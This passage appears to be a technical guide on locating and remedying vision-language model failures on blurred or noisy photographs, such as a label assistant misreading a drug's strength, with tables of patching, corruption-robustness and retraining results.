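The assistant fails on 27 real photographs and 15 artificial ones, so the filter underestimates the failure rate by 13 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The filter identifies some of the right boxes, since 12 fail in both versions and chance would produce only about 4 or 5. But it misses 15 of the 27 real failures. If only four answers fail on the second clear photograph, retaking the picture can't explain most of these failures.

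The kind of failure may differ even more. Suppose the assistant states a wrong strength in 18 of the 27 real failures but only 5 of the 15 artificial ones, and asks for another photograph in the rest. The filter would fail to reproduce most of the dangerous errors. The tester could add motion blur to imitate the phone's longer exposure, and should check the revised filter on boxes that weren't in the first comparison.

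## Locating the cause and choosing a remedy

A test with real photographs can show that the label assistant misreads blurred strengths, but it can't show why, and the remedy depends on the cause. The camera or the app may destroy the digits before the model receives them. The encoder may fail to represent them, or the language model may have a usable representation and still answer from the language prior.

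### The order of diagnosis

It makes sense to start at the camera end, because the first check needs only a saved file and a few people.

1. Did the detail reach the model? Save the picture after all resizing and have people who don't know the answer read the strength. If they can't, show them the original photograph, which separates a bad photograph from harmful shrinking.
2. Did the encoder keep it? Ask the model to transcribe the line that gives the strength, then ask again with the drug's name covered. If the reading becomes correct, the encoder probably kept the digits and the prior overruled them.
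3. Did the language model use it? If the transcription is correct but the answer to the user's question is wrong, the detail was available and the model didn't use it.

Suppose the assistant states the wrong drug strength for 60 photographs. People can't read 10 of the originals, and they can read another 14 only at full size. Of the remaining 36, the model transcribes 15 correctly, and it gets 8 more right once the drug's name is covered. The encoder is the likely cause of the last 13 errors. A better encoder would fix at most those 13, while close crops might fix 14 and a change to the prompt might fix up to 23.

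The second check is indirect, because the language model also writes the transcription. With an open model, a tester can train a probe on the encoder's output to see whether it still contains the digits. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares several models in this way at the encoder, after the connector and in the final answer. Noise, blur and snow appeared to do the least harm to the final answers, but only because little of the visual information reached those answers to begin with. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the encoder is robust to the damage.

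### Repairing an answer inside the model

Bhutani and colleagues ran a model on a damaged copy of a picture, replacing its image-token values with those from the clean original. They also measured how many tokens had to be replaced to restore the correct answer and how late in the language model the replacement still worked.

To find the most useful tokens, they gave each one the score

rᵢ = (cᵢ − dᵢ) · gᵢ.

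Here cᵢ and dᵢ are the token's lists of numbers in the clean and damaged runs, and gᵢ measures how small changes to those numbers would alter the log probability of the model's answer for the clean picture. A high score means restoring the token should push the model towards that answer. The researchers restored the highest-scoring tokens first and counted how many they needed to recover half of the answers that restoring every token recovered.

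The table gives these counts and each model's repair limit, which is the language-model layer at which restoring all the image tokens becomes less than half as effective as restoring them at the start. Decimal values are estimates that fall between layers.

| Model | Tokens needed, best first | Tokens needed, random order | Repair limit | Layers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.6 | 126.5 | 10.0 | 32 |
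| Qwen2-VL | 12.2 | 150.6 | 14.1 | 28 |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.4 | 199.9 | 17.4 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.6 | 89.4 | 13.0 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 | 22.2 | 53.1 | 26.4 | 48 |
| Idefics3 | | | 10.6 | 32 |
| Mistral 3.1 | | | 15.6 | 40 |

Restoring between 12 and 23 well-chosen tokens was enough, which for LLaVA-1.5 is under 3% of the picture's tokens. An app can't use this as a remedy, because choosing and restoring the tokens requires the clean picture. The effect is also smaller across all the damaged pictures, including those the models answered correctly anyway. In the four models with encoders, restoring every token corrected the answers for 14 to 20% of these pictures, and restoring the best 16 corrected 4 to 8%.

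Within each model, the repair limit was nearly the same for blur, noise and darkness. Gemma's limit varied with the question set, from layer 26 on MMBench to layer 22 on GQA, a test about everyday scenes.

Information can remain in the image tokens after it has stopped affecting the answer. In five models, probes on the image tokens at the deepest layer tested were 79 to 89% as accurate for damaged pictures as for clean ones, but restoring the tokens at that layer corrected at most 1.2% of the answers. A probe that finds "850" deep inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model used it.

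The experiment shows how late a correction can still work, but it can't identify which stage caused a failure. Restoring the tokens early almost recreates the clean run, so the correct answer should return whether the photograph or the encoder was at fault. The experiment also used only questions that the model had answered correctly with a clean picture, which excludes cases where the language model ignores clear evidence.

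The results come from seven open models tested on synthetic damage. Real dark photographs usually have no clean version to copy from. In a set of 543 such photographs, answers stopped depending on the image tokens more than two layers earlier than in the clear test pictures, but the task also differed.

### Why some corruptions do more harm

Knowing which property of a picture the encoder depends on would help in choosing a remedy. Saxena and colleagues connect the harm from enlargement, elastic distortion and glass blur to the way encoders cut pictures into patches. They suggest that the arrangement of detail within and between these patches matters most.

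In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation based on spatial frequency. Broad shapes and gradual shading are low frequencies, while edges and small print are high ones. An encoder's attention layers compute weighted averages, which smooth out fine variation, so they argue that models rely mainly on low frequencies. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on GQA-C and TextVQA-C, versions of GQA and TextVQA with 19 corruptions at five severities. The model's accuracy on uncorrupted images was 62.5% for GQA and 57.5% for TextVQA.

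The table's predictions follow from the simplest form of each explanation. The results from Usama and colleagues are for the highest severity.

| Damage | If patch structure matters most | If low frequencies matter most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | Little harm while the blur is much narrower than a patch | Harms small print more than large objects | About 7 points lost on both tests |
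| Random black and white pixels | Little harm, because the rest stays in place | Little harm, because averaging removes much of it | GQA fell to about 50%, TextVQA to 53% |
| Enlargement | Large harm | Little harm, because every pattern becomes coarser | Up to 34 points lost on MMBench |
| Elastic distortion | Large harm | Little harm, because the frequencies barely change | GQA fell to 49.3%, and MMBench by 25 points |

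Elastic distortion fits the patch explanation better than the frequency explanation. Enlargement seems to as well, but the software may have cropped the enlarged pictures, in which case the missing parts of the scene could explain the loss. JPEG compression, which removes mainly high frequencies, did little harm, as the frequency explanation predicts.

Neither explanation fits all the results. Mild solarising, which moves no pixels, lowered the MMBench score by 5.6 points, although questions about colour may account for some of that drop. Mild glass blur lowered the score by 8.1 points. Yet ImageNet-C's mildest setting swaps only neighbouring pixels, and one round of such swaps would leave at least three-quarters of the pixels in a 16-pixel-wide patch inside that patch.

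The frequency explanation accounts especially poorly for noise. Usama and colleagues argue that added high-frequency patterns conflict with the model's preference for low ones. But a model that smooths away fine detail should also smooth away much of the noise. If removing high frequencies is harmless because the model ignores them, and adding them is harmful because they conflict with its preference, the explanation can fit almost any result.

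Glass blur should harm reading more than recognising objects, but at the highest severity LLaVA-1.5 still scored 56% on TextVQA and just under 50% on GQA. The paper's summary contradicts these scores by listing glass blur among the most harmful corruptions for TextVQA. Picture size may partly explain the scores, since TextVQA's photographs are generally larger and shrinking them for the model would undo more of the blur's scrambling, whose distance is set in pixels.

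Neither study isolated its proposed cause. To test the patch explanation directly, a tester could swap pixels over the same distance in two copies of an image, allowing swaps across patch borders in only one. To test the frequency explanation, a tester could remove equal amounts of contrast from the coarse patterns in one copy and the fine patterns in another. Until someone runs such tests, it is safer to base the remedy on the measured failures than on either theory.

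### Restoring the picture before the model sees it

An app can clean up a picture before sending it to the model, which works even if the model is closed. Bhutani and colleagues tried this with Restormer, a neural network that removes noise from photographs. They counted only cases where the model answered correctly on the clean picture and wrongly on the noisy one, and where pasting in the clean picture's tokens restored the right answer. Restormer corrected the answer in 57% of these cases for LLaVA-1.5 (about 26 of 46, 95% range 42 to 70%) and 70% for Qwen2-VL (about 47 of 67, 95% range 58 to 80%). The ranges are wide because the samples are small.

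These conditions were favourable because this version of Restormer was built to remove Gaussian noise, the kind the researchers had added. By contrast, grain in a phone photo has already been through the camera's processing. The paper doesn't report how many correct answers became wrong after restoration. In DarkQA, enhancement helped with very dark pictures but lowered accuracy on slightly dim ones, so an app should restore a picture only when the damage is severe enough that tests show restoration helps.

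Restoration could also make an error harder to notice. A restoration network fills in detail from patterns it learned in training, and it might turn a smudged "850" into a sharp "500". The model would then receive a clear image of the wrong strength. A tester can check for this by restoring blurred photographs of both strengths and asking people to read the results.

### Training a model to cope with damage

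The other remedies require access to the model's weights. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) damaged image tokens rather than pictures during training. They added noise to about 10% of the tokens and replaced another 2% with a placeholder. The model had to reconstruct the clean features from a middle layer while also learning to answer questions. They switched off the extra parts after training, so answering takes no longer than before.

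In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on satellite images. They made copies of about 20,000 examples with artificial cloud and fog and with reworded questions, then had the model answer the clean and altered versions several times. They used a program to pick the best and worst answers to each example, and trained the model to prefer the best one on both the clean version and the version with both changes.

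The table gives accuracy in percent. The damage is strong noise in the first three rows, and cloud and fog together with reworded questions for RemoteShield. The last two columns show the drop in accuracy caused by the damage, in percentage points, before and after training.

| Training and test | Clean, before | Clean, after | Damaged, before | Damaged, after | Drop, before | Drop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
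| Token denoising, LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 61.9 | 63.5 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Token denoising, Qwen2.5-VL, GQA | 60.2 | 64.6 | 47.3 | 53.7 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Token denoising, Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 81.8 | 83.7 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 47.7 | 47.2 |
| RemoteShield, type of scene | 68.2 | 75.1 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| RemoteShield, questions | 71.4 | 89.5 | 58.3 | 86.7 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| RemoteShield, locating objects | 54.0 | 68.5 | 49.4 | 64.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

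In all six rows, the gain on clean pictures is more than half the gain on damaged ones, so these models mainly became better at the task. Only RemoteShield's answers to questions became much less sensitive to damage. The TextVQA row matters most for reading labels. With token denoising, Qwen2.5-VL still gave wrong answers to nearly two-thirds of the questions about text in noisy pictures.

Parikh and colleagues found that accuracy under noise, blur, weather and digital damage rose on all 11 tests for both models with detailed results. The main side effect was that two of the three models scored slightly lower on clean inputs in MME, a test of yes-or-no questions.

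Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, had a model describe its training pictures and added the descriptions to the questions. This was meant to make the text and the picture share more information, so that each could compensate for faults in the other. When half of the examples were captioned, SmolVLM models made 38.3% fewer errors caused by misleading pictures, but errors caused by language rose by 15.2% and errors involving both rose by 42.9%. Accuracy rose by only 4%, so much of the change was a shift from one kind of error to another. The method is therefore a poor choice for the metformin box, where the language prior causes the error.

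Adding more captions did not steadily improve results. In LLaVA-OneVision models, visual errors fell by 34.4% when a quarter of the examples had captions, but by only 6.5% when half did. The smallest SmolVLM's TextVQA score fell from 38.4 to 25.3 when half the examples had captions. In a separate experiment on detecting hateful memes, the researchers report that performance collapsed when every example had a caption.

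Developers might also try an encoder hardened against attacks. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, fitted several such encoders to LLaVA. FARE, a standard encoder with further training on attacked pictures, lowered average accuracy on clean questions from 54.5% to 48.5%, and on TextVQA from 42.9% to 31.0%. An encoder trained on attacked pictures from the start scored higher than FARE, at 51.9% and 39.0%. Both scored lower than the standard encoder on a test for invented objects.

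Training the rest of LLaVA on attacked pictures while keeping the standard encoder lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 36.5%, and a strong attack still reduced the score to zero.

A model that resists deliberate attacks may still fail on blur or grain, and the two problems can need opposite remedies. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to attacked pictures restored much of the standard model's performance, because the noise disrupted the attacker's carefully chosen pattern. An accidentally blurred label has no such pattern, so adding noise would only hide more of the print.

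### Retesting fairly

A retest should use damage that played no part in training or in choosing the remedy. Parikh and colleagues partly meet this standard, because they trained on damaged tokens and tested on damaged pictures. The same software added cloud and fog to RemoteShield's training and test pictures. Min and colleagues varied the strength of the damage and tried a new kind of text error, but not a new kind of image damage. For the label assistant, a tester could keep one type of blur, one phone and a set of real photographs out of training.

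The report should give clean accuracy, damaged accuracy and the drop between them, because a small drop can be misleading. When Min and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on a simple mixture of clean and damaged examples, the relative drop in its accuracy at locating objects fell from 8.5% to 5.6%, slightly better than RemoteShield's 6.0%. But its accuracy on damaged pictures also fell, from 49.4% to 48.2%, and the drop shrank only because clean accuracy fell further.

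It also helps to train a comparison model on undamaged versions of the same examples, to show whether gains come merely from extra training. Parikh and colleagues did this and could rule out that explanation for their gains. In Min and colleagues' comparison, training on clean examples alone raised accuracy in locating objects from 54.0% to 56.4% on clean pictures but lowered it from 49.4% to 46.3% on damaged ones. Extra training can therefore make a model less resistant to damage even as its accuracy on clean pictures improves.

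Finally, the tester should count needless refusals on readable pictures, both clear and damaged. Suppose that, on 200 readable blurred labels, retraining reduces the number of wrong strengths an assistant states from 40 to 12 but increases its requests for another photograph from 10 to 60. Its correct answers have then fallen from 150 to 128. Training models to decline questions about missing images also risked needless refusals, and retraining Whisper on silence alone made it drop real speech.

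### Matching remedies to causes

The table lists a first remedy for each cause and the side effect to check in the retest.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | First remedy to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't read the original photograph | The camera lost the detail | Ask for another photograph | Refusals of readable photographs |
| People can read the original but not the resized copy | Resizing | A close crop or overlapping tiles | Objects cut in two, and token use |
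| People can read a grainy copy but the model can't | The encoder handles noise badly | Remove the noise above a tested level | Wrong digits in restored pictures, and accuracy on mildly noisy ones |
| The model also fails on other kinds of readable damage | Gaps in the model's training | Another model, or training with token denoising | Reading of small print, and damage kept out of training |
| Covering the drug's name corrects the reading | The language prior | Send a crop of the strength alone | Uncommon strengths |
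| The transcription is right but the answer is wrong | The language model doesn't use the detail | Transcribe first, then answer from the transcript | Questions that depend on the rest of the picture |
| One known kind of damage is common, such as cloud | Training pictures were too clean | Training on matched clean and damaged pairs | Clean accuracy, and other kinds of damage |
| The model describes a picture that never arrived | Training had no examples of missing pictures | A check for missing or blank files in the app | Wrong pictures that pass the check |
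| Failures occur only with deliberately altered pictures | An attack | A hardened encoder | Clean accuracy, and reading of small print |
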